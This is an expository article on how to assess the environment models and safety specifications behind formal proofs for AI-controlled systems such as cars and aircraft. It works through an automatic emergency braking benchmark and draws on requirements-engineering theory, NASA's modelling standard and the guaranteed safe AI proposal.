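# Judging the world models and specifications used to verify AI-enabled safety-critical systems

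## What a safety proof for an AI-controlled system depends on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers intend. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers now apply it to cars, aircraft and robots that contain learned components. These components, usually neural networks, get their behaviour from training data rather than a written design. For a car, the proof shows that a mathematical description of the car and its surroundings, not the physical car, meets a written statement of what counts as safe. People write both the description and the statement, and the proof can be correct even if either is wrong.

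Every verification starts from three inputs. The system is what is being tested, such as a braking controller with its neural networks. The environment model describes everything outside the controller that affects the outcome, such as vehicle physics, other road users, weather and sensors. The specification defines precisely, in the terms of the environment model, which behaviour counts as safe. A program called the verifier checks whether the system can ever break the specification in that environment. It has to analyse the closed loop, in which controller and environment act on each other over time, because a late braking command that is harmless once may be unsafe if repeated fifty times in a row.

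Ideally the answer is yes or no, but in practice it is often inconclusive. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in a violation, and some tools attach to a "yes" a certificate that another program can check. Working out exactly which states a system with a neural network can reach is usually too hard, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the modelled system cannot reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the analysis doesn't establish whether the system can reach them.

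A bad environment model is much easier to notice when the verifier returns a counterexample than when it returns a proof. An engineer will replay a counterexample, and if it includes a pedestrian running at 200 km/h, she will fix the model. A proof doesn't include a run to inspect. An error that makes the modelled world less dangerous than the real one therefore leads to more proofs, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

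### The braking example

An automatic emergency braking system detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the car would otherwise hit it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, turned one into a benchmark for verifiers. The car approaches a stopped vehicle. Two numbers describe the situation: the distance d to the obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a controller network converts that estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. Every 0.05 seconds the model updates:

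d′ = d − 0.05 v

v′ = v − 0.05 a, where a = 2.53 + 5.40 u

The specification is that the speed must reach zero before the distance does.

The constants, in metres per second squared, come from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which took them from the released model. Cai and colleagues print the deceleration as 0.009u + 0.0042. If these coefficients were in metres per second squared, the car would need almost four kilometres to stop from 10 m/s. The two versions agree if the printed coefficients are fractions of the 30 m/s speed range lost in each step: 0.0042 × 30 / 0.05 is 2.52, and 0.009 × 30 / 0.05 is 5.40. An assessor should check units in this way early.

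A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. At full braking the modelled car slows at 7.93 m/s², so it stops from 30 m/s (108 km/h) in about 57 metres. The 0.05-second time steps add less than a metre to this distance.

When the command u is 0, the modelled car still slows at 2.53 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and stops from 17 m/s (61 km/h) in about 57 metres. A real car coasting on a level road with the throttle closed loses speed far more slowly. In the emergency-braking model in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), only the braking input changes the speed, and it ranges from 0 to 2.5. If the units are the same, the hardest braking in that model slows the car slightly less than coasting does in the benchmark.

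The figure of 2.53 may simply be how the simulated car behaves off the throttle, since the benchmark builds on a braking system that Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, implemented in CARLA, a driving simulator. An assessor should still question this modelling choice, because it affects what the proof shows. By the stopping-distance formula, the car halts in time without any braking from nearly two fifths of the distance and speed combinations in the benchmark's range. Since the command can only add deceleration, the car would stop from those states whatever the networks output. For those states, a proof of safety is correct but provides no evidence about the camera or the controller. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reuses the vehicle model to test another verifier on the same braking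 system.

### Verification, validation and "world models"

Verifying the braking system means showing that it meets the specification in the environment model. Validation means showing that the equations in the environment model resemble the car closely enough, and that the specification, stopping before the obstacle, is what safety requires. The doubt about 2.53 m/s² is a matter for validation. It remains even if a verifier settles every state in the benchmark, as Akinwande and colleagues' tool does for the greyscale version.

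The phrase "world model" has two meanings here. Safety engineers use it as another name for the environment model, the description of aerodynamics, sensors, people and so on against which a design has to hold up. In machine learning it normally means a neural network trained to predict or generate what a system will observe, and "learned world model" is the less ambiguous term for that. A learned world model can be part of an environment model. For example, Akinwande and colleagues trained a network of about 29,000 parameters to generate a camera image from the distance, the speed and the height of the sun. They used it in place of the camera, and the pair of equations above formed the rest of the environment model. An engineer can read the equations and question each constant, but can't read the network in this way. Akinwande and colleagues judged the network by comparing its images with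 simulated frames kept out of training.

"World model" can also mean a model inside the system itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, use the term for the picture of nearby roads, vehicles and pedestrians that a self-driving car builds as it drives. They hold that nobody can give strong assurance that this picture is accurate when learned perception produces it. For verification, this kind of model is part of the system under test. An assessor who reads that a team has "validated the world model" should therefore find out which kind the team means.

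### From the machine to the road

That correct software can fail through a wrong belief about its surroundings is an old observation. The standard formulation comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in 1997, and in 2000 they condensed it into a reference model with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter. As Zave sums it up, a requirement is about the environment and about nothing else. The relation at the centre of the framework fits on one line:

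K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the environment. S describes what the machine does at its boundary with the environment. K is domain knowledge, the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that K and S together entail R. In this literature, "specification" refers to S, but the specification given to a verifier, the statement of safe behaviour, corresponds to R.

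For the braking system, R is that the car stops short of the obstacle. The controller receives pixels and a speed reading and emits a braking command, and S can only relate these to each other. K connects them to the road by describing how an obstacle thirty metres away looks to the camera and how much deceleration a given command produces. Suppose K includes the deceleration figure of 2.53 m/s², but the real car slows at a tenth of that rate when coasting. The entailment is still valid and the controller satisfies S, but the car may hit the obstacle.

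The meaning of each symbol also needs attention. Zave and Jackson's framework requires a designation for each basic term about the environment. *Terminology*, a set of course definitions drawn from their paper, explains a designation as an informal description of the term's meaning. For example, d could be the distance from the front bumper or from a camera behind the windscreen. These distances could differ by more than a metre, but the proof is the same for both.

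For conventional software, somebody writes S and a reviewer can read it. Training produces network weights instead of a readable S, so the verifier has to reason directly from K and the weights. K must now also include which images the camera can deliver in each situation. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known way to model mathematically what images are possible in the real world. They use a generated substitute and add that safety with the substitute does not guarantee safety on the road.

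### When a result about the model carries over

A recent survey makes the step from model to reality explicit. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment, and separated two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property proved about a model m together with offline artefacts x, such as training data or pre-trained networks. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable statement about a real system w under the conditions e that it meets in use. An assumption A is a condition on all four, u = (w, e, m, x), which must be capable of being true and of being false. The connection is:

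(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

In words, if the model has the property and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and reality, the real system has the corresponding property. Their example of an assumption that involves all four ingredients is "no distribution shift", which means that the observations the system receives in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to build and calibrate the model. Engineers can test this assumption and may find that it does not hold.

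In the braking benchmark, Ĝ states that the modelled car, starting from a given range of states, stops before its distance to the obstacle reaches zero. The proof assumes that the obstacle stands still, the speed reading is exact, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds without delay. It also assumes that the camera delivers only images that the generated substitute could also have produced. Because the equations contain no disturbance term, it further assumes that each command produces the deceleration in the formula on every road surface and slope. Several of these assumptions are plainly false of ordinary driving if taken literally. A false assumption means that this proof does not support G, but it does not prove that the car is unsafe, because G may still be true for other reasons.

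Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but a proof that the assumptions imply the guarantee needs them to be sufficient when taken together. An assessor therefore has to find out whether each listed assumption holds and whether the list is complete. Completeness is harder to check because nothing in the document shows that an assumption is missing. The survey by Li and colleagues gives some reason to expect gaps. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 research papers published between 2014 and 2024, and only 8.5% of the labels they assigned to these assumptions concerned sensing or perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, though many of the systems contained neural networks.

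### Where verification sits in the engineering of critical systems

Proof is a late stage in a longer process. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the assurance of critical systems for decades, give a simplified account of it in Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Traditional safety engineering, as practised for aircraft flight control, has eight steps in their version:

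1. Describe the environment. For an autopilot this covers the airframe, aerodynamics, weather, sensors with their failure modes, and the people and other systems involved.
2. State the system requirements as effects on the environment, such as holding altitude within a given range, and leave open how the system will achieve them.
3. Analyse the hazards: find the circumstances in which environment and requirements together could lead to harm, for example an uncommanded pitch down.
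4. Write the safety requirements, which constrain the system requirements, set acceptable failure rates and call for defence in depth. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure condition.
5. Validate the requirements by establishing that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard. A remedy can introduce hazards of its own, as a fire suppression system does when it fails, so the engineers repeat the process until it settles.
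6. Specify how the system is to work, and send any newly discovered hazard back to the earlier steps.
7. Implement the system and verify that the design and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that all of this is enough to justify putting the system into service.

The environment model belongs to step 1 and the specification that a verifier checks belongs to step 4. (The "system specification" of step 6 is a description of the design.)

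Bloomfield and Rushby judge that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry verifies mostly by code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures to step 5, requirements validation, and through it to the earlier steps. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in a single such sensor. The software could therefore meet its requirements and still bring the aircraft down.

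The claim partly reflects how failures are classified. Step 5 can implicate steps 1 to 4 and "wider organisational and institutional failure", so it covers almost anything other than a coding error. The record also comes from an industry that verifies its software slowly, expensively and well, and whose engineers understand how that software works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that steps 6 and 7 are difficult for systems built on machine learning, so aviation's clean verification record doesn't justify taking less care over verifying a neural network. In both settings, though, good verification offers no protection against a wrong requirement or a missing hazard, and learned components don't make those rarer.

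Bloomfield and Rushby assess guaranteed safe AI against the same eight steps. Guaranteed safe AI is a research proposal to obtain quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems from a world model, a formal safety specification and a verifier. Its proponents grade each of these components on a scale of levels. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it an exception among AI safety frameworks, most of which, in their reading, rely on weak forms of assurance such as red teaming. But they find only steps 1, 4 and 7 in it. They allow that the others may be implicit, but they regard hazard analysis, requirements validation and the safety case as the most important and most failure-prone steps, and want them handled explicitly.

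The braking benchmark has the same three parts: vehicle equations with a stand-in for the camera, a rule about stopping, and a verifier. A controller that brakes at full force from the start, whether or not there is an obstacle, satisfies that rule as well as any controller could. A hazard analysis is needed to account for the driver behind, who has to react to that braking but is not in the model.

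## Choosing the quality criteria and how strictly to apply them

Published lists of what makes a good model or requirement are long, and practitioners tend to approve of everything on them. In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a study of requirements for explainable software, participants rated 21 properties, and agreement was generally high across the list. An assessor can't tell from such approval which properties a particular proof depends on. A more useful method is to start from the claim, suppose the proof is correct, look for ways the real system could still do harm, and derive a criterion from each.

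### Deriving the criteria

The claim is that the braking system stops the car short of a stationary vehicle. The environment model may leave out something that affects stopping, such as ice (scope). It may include the right things but get their behaviour wrong, as the benchmark seems to do by having the car decelerate at 2.53 m/s² when the brakes are not applied (fidelity). If the brakes are stronger in the model than on the car, a proof can be false on the road, whereas weaker ones only make the proof harder to get (direction of error). The model may use one figure for deceleration when the real value varies widely with tyres, load and road surface (stated uncertainty). It may also match the car well at 50 km/h on dry asphalt, where the engineers tested it, but badly at 100 km/h in rain (validity domain).

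Interpretability, tractability and traceability matter less directly, because a model can lack all three and still be accurate. But any errors it does have are then more likely to remain. Reviewers can't spot a wrong constant in a model they can't read. If the verifier can't finish, the team will shrink the model or the range of states until it can, and the proof will then cover less than the claim. If nobody knows which car a constant came from, nobody will think to update it when the car changes.

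The specification can be wrong even if the model is perfect. If it doesn't say where on the car to measure distance from, two engineers may choose different points (clarity). Its rules may also conflict (consistency). For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from an obstacle, has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, which breaks a comfort rule against braking harder than 3 m/s². Even if a team proves the stopping rule and the comfort rule in separate scenarios, a car in this situation on the road will have to break one of them.

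Rules can be consistent with each other but unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy them all. By the stopping-distance formula, the modelled car cannot stop in time in nearly a third of the benchmark's combinations of distance and speed, even if it brakes fully from the first instant. A team can get a proof only by excluding those combinations, but real cars sometimes detect an obstacle that late. In many of the remaining combinations the car stops without braking, so the controller determines the outcome in only about three in ten of all combinations.

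Non-vacuity means that the situation a rule covers does come up in the model, so the rule doesn't hold just because it is never tested. Completeness against hazards means that at least one rule covers each hazard. Measurability means that the quantity a rule concerns can be measured on the road, since otherwise nobody will notice when the real car breaks the rule. Agreement with intent means that behaviour that satisfies the rules is also what people want. A car that brakes constantly on an empty road can satisfy every rule and still fail this last criterion.

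| Criterion | Question to answer | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Environment model* | | | |
| Scope | Does the model include everything that can change the outcome? | Comparison with the hazard analysis and the operational design domain | The model has no following traffic |
| Fidelity | Does the modelled behaviour match the real behaviour that the claim depends on? | Measurements on the real system, separate from the data behind the model | The car slows sharply without braking |
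| Direction of error | Where the model is wrong, is the modelled task harder than the real one? | Proof or tests that the modelled behaviours contain the measured ones | The modelled brakes are new and the real ones are worn |
| Stated uncertainty | How far could each value be off? | Ranges or probabilities with their sources; sensitivity analysis | One deceleration figure serves for all roads |
| Validity domain | Did the tests cover the conditions in which people will rely on the result? | Test points plotted against the operating range | Dry-road tests support a claim about rain |
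| Interpretability | Can an expert find a wrong assumption by reading the model? | Independent review, ideally with some planted errors | Nobody can read the network that generates the images |
| Tractability | Can the verifier settle the whole model over the whole range? | A record of settled, unsettled and excluded states | The team drops the states that the tool can't settle |
| Traceability | Where did each equation, constant and dataset come from? | A versioned record that links each one to a test or source | A constant comes from an earlier car |
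| *Specification* | | | |
| Clarity | Would two readers judge the same run in the same way? | A description of each term; independent readers who classify sample runs | "Distance" has two possible starting points |
| Consistency | Can one run satisfy all the rules? | An automated consistency check | A comfort limit rules out an emergency stop |
| Realizability | Could any controller meet the rules from every permitted starting state? | A working controller, or a proof that none exists | The car must stop from 30 m/s in 20 metres |
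| Non-vacuity | Does the situation that each rule covers arise in the model? | A sample run that triggers each rule | A rule covers sensor faults, but the modelled sensors never fail |
| Completeness against hazards | Does every hazard have a rule that removes or limits it? | Links from the hazard log to the rules | No rule limits needless braking |
| Measurability | Can people tell whether the real system keeps the rule? | A measuring procedure of known accuracy | The car has no independent sensor for the true distance |
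| Agreement with intent | Would experts accept the behaviour that the rules allow? | Expert review of runs near the boundary of each rule | A car that never stops braking passes |

### What existing catalogues cover

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, 2018) is the general international standard for requirements, confirmed in April 2025. It treats single requirements and sets of requirements in separate clauses. *UOOR* (2025), which is about writing traceable requirements, says a good requirement is necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct, conforming and traceable. Most of the specification criteria have a counterpart on that list, but some counterparts are weaker. In the definitions that *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024) takes from the standard, a requirement is "complete" if its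 description contains all the information needed to understand it, so a rule about stopping can be complete even if the specification has no rule about the car behind. "Feasible" means achievable within the system's constraints at acceptable risk, which is weaker than showing that some controller succeeds whatever the modelled environment does. Nothing on the list corresponds to non-vacuity, probably because the question only arises when there is a formal model to check the requirement against.

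A requirement is "correct" in the standard's sense if it accurately represents the need, which is hard to judge by reading. *QUARE* (2026) compared three systems in which several language models draft requirements together, and two people scored 74 of the results against five criteria from 29148. All three systems scored close to the maximum of 5 on correctness and consistency. These scores may be deserved, but scores near the maximum for everything can't separate a good specification from a bad one. There may also be no single statement of the need to compare a requirement with. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for learned systems rarely arrive as complete formal specifications, and engineers have to gather them from regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and people's unstated expectations.

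For learned systems, the larger gap is data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study in which Vogelsang and Borg found that requirements for machine learning have to cover training data, runtime data and model behaviour. For the network that estimates the braking system's distance, the choice of training images determines much of what a written design would otherwise specify. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". They also summarise the safety criteria they found in the literature: explainable algorithms, formal verification, statistical validation where formal verification doesn't scale, quantified uncertainty, and monitoring in operation. An assessor could confirm all five without checking whether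 the environment model used in the formal verification resembles real road conditions.

NASA first developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations*, now NASA-STD-7009B (2024), in response to a 2004 report on the wider lessons of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Assessors rate a finished model on five factors: the pedigree of its data, verification, validation, technical review, and the management of the development process. They rate each set of results on six more: how well the proposed use fits the permitted uses, the pedigree of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, robustness to small changes, review, and management. Each factor has levels from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, and a model has to meet every condition of a level to reach it.

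In the validation factor, for example, Level 2 means that the model agrees with data from a similar system, Level 3 with data from the real system in a representative environment, and Level 4 with data from the real system in its operating environment over the full range of operation. Engineers may compare the model with a more detailed simulation instead, but only if that simulation has itself been validated to the same level. Akinwande and colleagues compared their image generator with frames from a simulator, so the generator's validation level can be no higher than the level to which the simulator has been validated against real roads.

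Learned models fit the validation scale badly at Level 1, which requires a valid conceptual model (a description of the physical components and processes, with the assumptions behind it). NASA allows no higher validation level without one. A network trained on images has an architecture and a dataset but no such description. A strict assessor would have to score it 0 no matter how well its images match real ones, while a lenient one would have to accept a description of the training data instead. NASA's data pedigree factor, however, can be applied to training data with little change.

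The scale also doesn't account for the direction of a model's error. For a comparison to be favourable, NASA requires at least that the uncertainty intervals around the modelled and measured results overlap. A model that slightly overstates braking strength does as well on this test as one that slightly understates it, and a model with wide uncertainty intervals passes more easily than a precise one. The standard leaves the exact acceptance criteria to each project, so an assessor can and should ask for a one-sided test. None of the eleven factors covers interpretability or whether a verifier can handle the model.

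### Whether a higher level means a better model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the paper that defines the guaranteed safe AI proposal, rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented":

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
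- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the safety specification has to hold in every possible world.

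The braking benchmark's image generator is at Level 1, and its two vehicle equations would be at Level 3 if experts audited them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of mix, with stronger models of engineered parts and weaker models of people. They also place manually written models at Level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with their definitions because an engineer can write an equation by hand without deriving it from physics.

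Level 5 covers every possible world, including worlds in which the brakes do nothing and no controller could meet the stopping rule. It is therefore not a better model of the road than Level 4, but it suits claims that don't depend on the surroundings, such as the claim that the braking command always stays between 0 and 1. In general, these levels sort models by how people build and check them, whereas NASA's levels rise with the evidence about a given model, which is closer to what an assessor needs. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, an early proposal for such a scale, Blattnig, Green and colleagues describe their scale as a measure of the rigour of modelling practice.

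A formal, readable model can still match its subject poorly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write formal models of nine simple games, with three attempts at each game. The format sets out players, states, actions, transition probabilities and what each player can observe. Of the 135 resulting models, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit of whether the model runs and is internally consistent. Only 28 matched the researchers' reference model, although the comparison went no further than three moves into each game. The average agreement score was 0.37 out of 1. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the score can change when a model merely splits one state into two. Even so, neither the audit nor an automated checklist of the models' content, which all 135 passed, picked out the models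 that differed from the reference. Dalrymple and colleagues say that models written in this way could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. These results suggest that a model's level would depend on the audit rather than the format.

The specification scale runs from 0 to 7 and combines how much the specification covers with who or what interprets it. Level 1 relies on human judges, Level 2 on natural-language rules interpreted by a black-box AI, and Level 3 on hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 4 allows neural components inside the logic to stand for human concepts, Level 5 has AI-written parts that people audit, Level 6 is a comprehensive hand-written specification, and Level 7 encodes everything humans might want. The stopping rule is at Level 3. If a neural network were used to identify obstacles, the rule would move to Level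 4 and cover more, but it would be less clear. A task as narrow as emergency braking may need nothing above Level 3. Neither scale includes consistency, realizability, non-vacuity or measured fidelity, although the paper's text requires predictive accuracy, stated uncertainty and, where feasible, conservative over-approximation. An assessor should hold a team to those requirements rather than to a level number.

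### When the criteria conflict

Each realistic detail adds to the verifier's work. The benchmark describes its car by distance and speed alone. If a verifier divides each of these into 100 intervals, it has 10,000 cells to examine. Adding road friction, slope and brake temperature, divided the same way, raises the total to ten billion. Verifiers can use more efficient methods than this, but the neural networks also add work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft technical specification that went back to committee in October 2025, notes that verifying deep networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

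The safest way to simplify a model is to make it less precise while still covering all the real behaviour. For example, a team could leave out friction, slope and temperature and let full braking produce any deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s². This over-approximation keeps the model at two dimensions, and it contains the real behaviour as long as the actual deceleration falls within that range. Using a single figure of 7.93 m/s² instead would be just as tractable, but the resulting proof wouldn't apply to a wet road.

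Cautious assumptions also limit what can be proved safe. Braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 60 metres only from about 22 m/s (79 km/h) or less, so no controller could be proved safe at motorway speeds without a camera that sees further. The problem is worse with models of people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them, which keeps the model readable where an accurate one would be too complex to interpret. But if the set includes a pedestrian who may step out at any moment, only a very slow car can be proved safe. A team then has to narrow the set, and it needs evidence to justify that added assumption.

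A strong score on one criterion doesn't make up for a weak score on another. NASA advises against combining its factor scores because the factors are largely independent. If they were averaged, a model with excellent records but no validation would get a middling score, even though nobody knows whether the model is right.

### How the severity of harm sets the standard

NASA varies the rigour it requires of a model using a grid that grades the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence on that decision, each on a five-level scale. Influence is "controlling" when there is no other information to go on, and negligible when there is ample test data from the real system in its real environment. If a wrong decision could cause death or permanent disability, which NASA classes as catastrophic, a model with moderate or greater influence is a clear candidate for the full standard.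 If the model has less influence, project managers and NASA's technical authority decide how much of the standard to apply. The grid also has a zone where there is no pressing reason to follow the standard, but it includes no models used for potentially fatal decisions.

If a proof is the only evidence for the braking system's safety, its model needs the strictest treatment. A team can lower the demand on the model by testing real cars, but it should be careful about calling the test data "ample". People often turn to proofs because the failures they fear are too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Ten thousand uneventful stops on dry roads are good evidence about braking on dry roads but almost no evidence about a rare failure in low sun. An assessor should treat test data as reducing the model's influence only where the data bears on the same claim as the proof.

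The grid determines how much of the standard to apply, but the project still has to set a minimum level for each factor. Blattnig and colleagues separated the required level from the achieved one, which makes it harder for a team to accept whatever level it has reached. For uncertainty, the requirement can be a number. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, so a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Full braking from 30 m/s takes about 76 of the benchmark's steps. An error probability of one in a thousand per step therefore guarantees only about a 93% chance that the proved stop happens, which is far too low for a car.

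### One stated use or many

NASA defines validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Under this definition, a model can only be called valid for a stated use. Developers record the permissible uses when they release a model, and anyone proposing a new use has to compare it with those. Earlier successful uses count in the model's favour, but they count less the more the new use differs from them. NASA (2026) has added an appendix on use statements to a draft handbook for the standard.

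Some work on learned world models takes the same view. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* bases the duty to validate on how a model is used, not on its class, because an error in a shared environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) argues that a mission-critical model needs verified fidelity to a specific physical system, and that photorealistic images are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that models built for prediction usually leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies. Such a model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an assessor needs to know how reduced visibility affects a particular car's braking.

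*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a more general approach, in which agents learn world models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis, and refine them as they go. The paper points to existing methods that learn a simplified model with a measurable abstraction error, which is how far the model departs from the original. The components are still separate, and the paper presents their combination as a vision. If it worked, reusing a model would take much less work, because each new user could check whether the known error is small enough for their claim.

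Anyone choosing quality criteria has to start from the claim the model is meant to support. The benchmark's odd coasting figure does little harm when researchers only want to test a verifier, as in *Closing the Loop*, but it matters more to someone who wants to put the car on a road. An error that is conservative for one claim can also be unsafe for another. If the modelled brakes are weaker than the real ones, the model underestimates the car's ability to stop in time, which is conservative. But it also overestimates how long the driver behind has to react, because the real car slows more abruptly. A team can reuse the equations for the second claim, but it has to validate them again.

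## Checking that the environment model covers what matters

Measuring the accuracy of the modelled braking force won't reveal that the model leaves out icy roads. To find omissions, an assessor needs a list of what the model should include, drawn up independently of the model. The hazards are a good source for this list, because the model can safely leave out anything that can't contribute to a hazard.

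### From hazards to a list

For each hazard, the team lists the entities, conditions, faults and human actions that could contribute to it, and gives each item one of three marks. "Modelled" means the item appears in the model as a variable or rule with a stated range. "Bounded" means the model doesn't describe the item, but the proof relies on a stated limit to its effect, such as a maximum delay before the brakes act. "Left out" means the proof doesn't account for the item, and the team has to give a reason. The reason may be that the item can't affect this hazard, that the operational design domain (ODD) excludes it, or that it is so rare that the people responsible accept the risk. The verifier's inability to handle an item isn't a sufficient reason to leave it out.

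For the hazard that the car hits a stopped vehicle, the list for the braking benchmark might begin like this:

| Item | Mark | What an assessor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | Modelled as a distance | The kinds of vehicle that count, such as a low trailer |
| Camera images | Modelled by an image generator | The treatment of night, rain and a dirty lens |
| Road friction and slope | Bounded: each command gives a fixed deceleration | A range that includes wet roads and descents |
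| Speed reading | Bounded: no error | The largest real error, and the effect of a failed sensor |
| Brake delay | Bounded: none | The longest delay measured on the car |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Left out | A reason, such as a rule on whether the pedal overrides the brakes |
| Following traffic | Left out | A reason that also deals with being pushed from behind |

When assessing whether the car stops in time, a team can easily overlook following traffic, even though a rear impact could push the car into the vehicle ahead. For the hazard of needless braking, following traffic is the most important thing to model. The team therefore has to work out what the environment model must include for each hazard separately.

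Engineers brainstorming together will think of the obvious items. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) describes a more systematic method for finding hazards outside the vehicle. It combines guidewords such as "unsecured", "illegal" and "exploding" with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things found on and around roads. For example, "exploding" and "manhole" give an exploding manhole, and Czarnecki found recordings of several. Analysts discard the combinations that make no sense, then search public dashcam and phone videos for examples of the rest. They also add things they see in the videos that are missing from the vocabulary.

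The resulting catalogue has more than 300 hazardous conditions, with over 1,000 recordings. People tend to upload unusual events, which helps fill a gap in the standard self-driving datasets, where the driving is overwhelmingly uneventful. But because of this bias, a team can't use the recordings to estimate how often a condition occurs. Worn brakes and failed sensors need a separate analysis because they arise inside the car. *AV-SLAF* links the environment to the vehicle by combining layers of ODD conditions with a model of the vehicle's control structure. In a case study of autonomous port vehicles, this produced 84 pairs, each consisting of a performance limitation and a condition that triggers it.

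Perception often has to be classed as "bounded", because nobody can write down every image a camera might deliver. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to calculate the bound. The method first checks that the rest of the system is safe when perception is perfect. It then derives the weakest assumption about the perception output that keeps the system safe, meaning the one that rules out as little as possible. For the braking car, this assumption might let the network overestimate a long distance by several metres but a short one by very little. Proving that the real camera and network always meet the assumption remains infeasible, so engineers have to test for violations and monitor for them in use.

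### Starting states and time horizon

The range of starting states limits what a proof establishes, just as objects missing from the model do. A proof for the benchmark has to exclude states from which the car can't stop in time. Such states can occur on the road, for example when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary queue, so excluding them needs a reason, like any other omission.

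A verifier can miss a collision that happens after its time horizon. Suppose it checks 2.5 seconds, or 50 steps, of a run that starts at 30 m/s and 55 metres from the obstacle. With full braking, the modelled car hasn't hit anything by the end, so a claim of "no collision within 2.5 seconds" is true. But it is still travelling at about 10 m/s with less than five metres left, and it needs more than six to stop. A short horizon is harmless only if every run ends in a state that stays safe, such as standing still in front of the obstacle.

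### What researchers state and what they leave out

The survey by Li and colleagues gives an idea of which items tend to be missing. It covers 104 papers, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and enforcing safety while a system operates. The researchers recorded 321 guarantees from these papers and the 423 assumptions behind them. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, for a total of 637.

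Modelling assumptions, about how the model simplifies the system and where it is valid, make up 53.8% of the labels. Another 19.0% are external constraints, such as other agents and faults, 18.7% are physical assumptions, and the remaining 8.5% concern sensing and perception. Subtracting the more common labels from these totals leaves about 4% for the two labels on neural networks and about 2% for human behaviour and faults together.

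Perception errors can cause crashes, yet perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Papers on systems with neural networks mostly treat the network as a general kind of model, such as a smooth function. If the guarantee then fails, nobody can tell whether a property of the network was responsible. Sensing assumptions can be easy to state. One paper in the survey assumes that at most k of any m consecutive readings go missing, which an engineer can check against a log.

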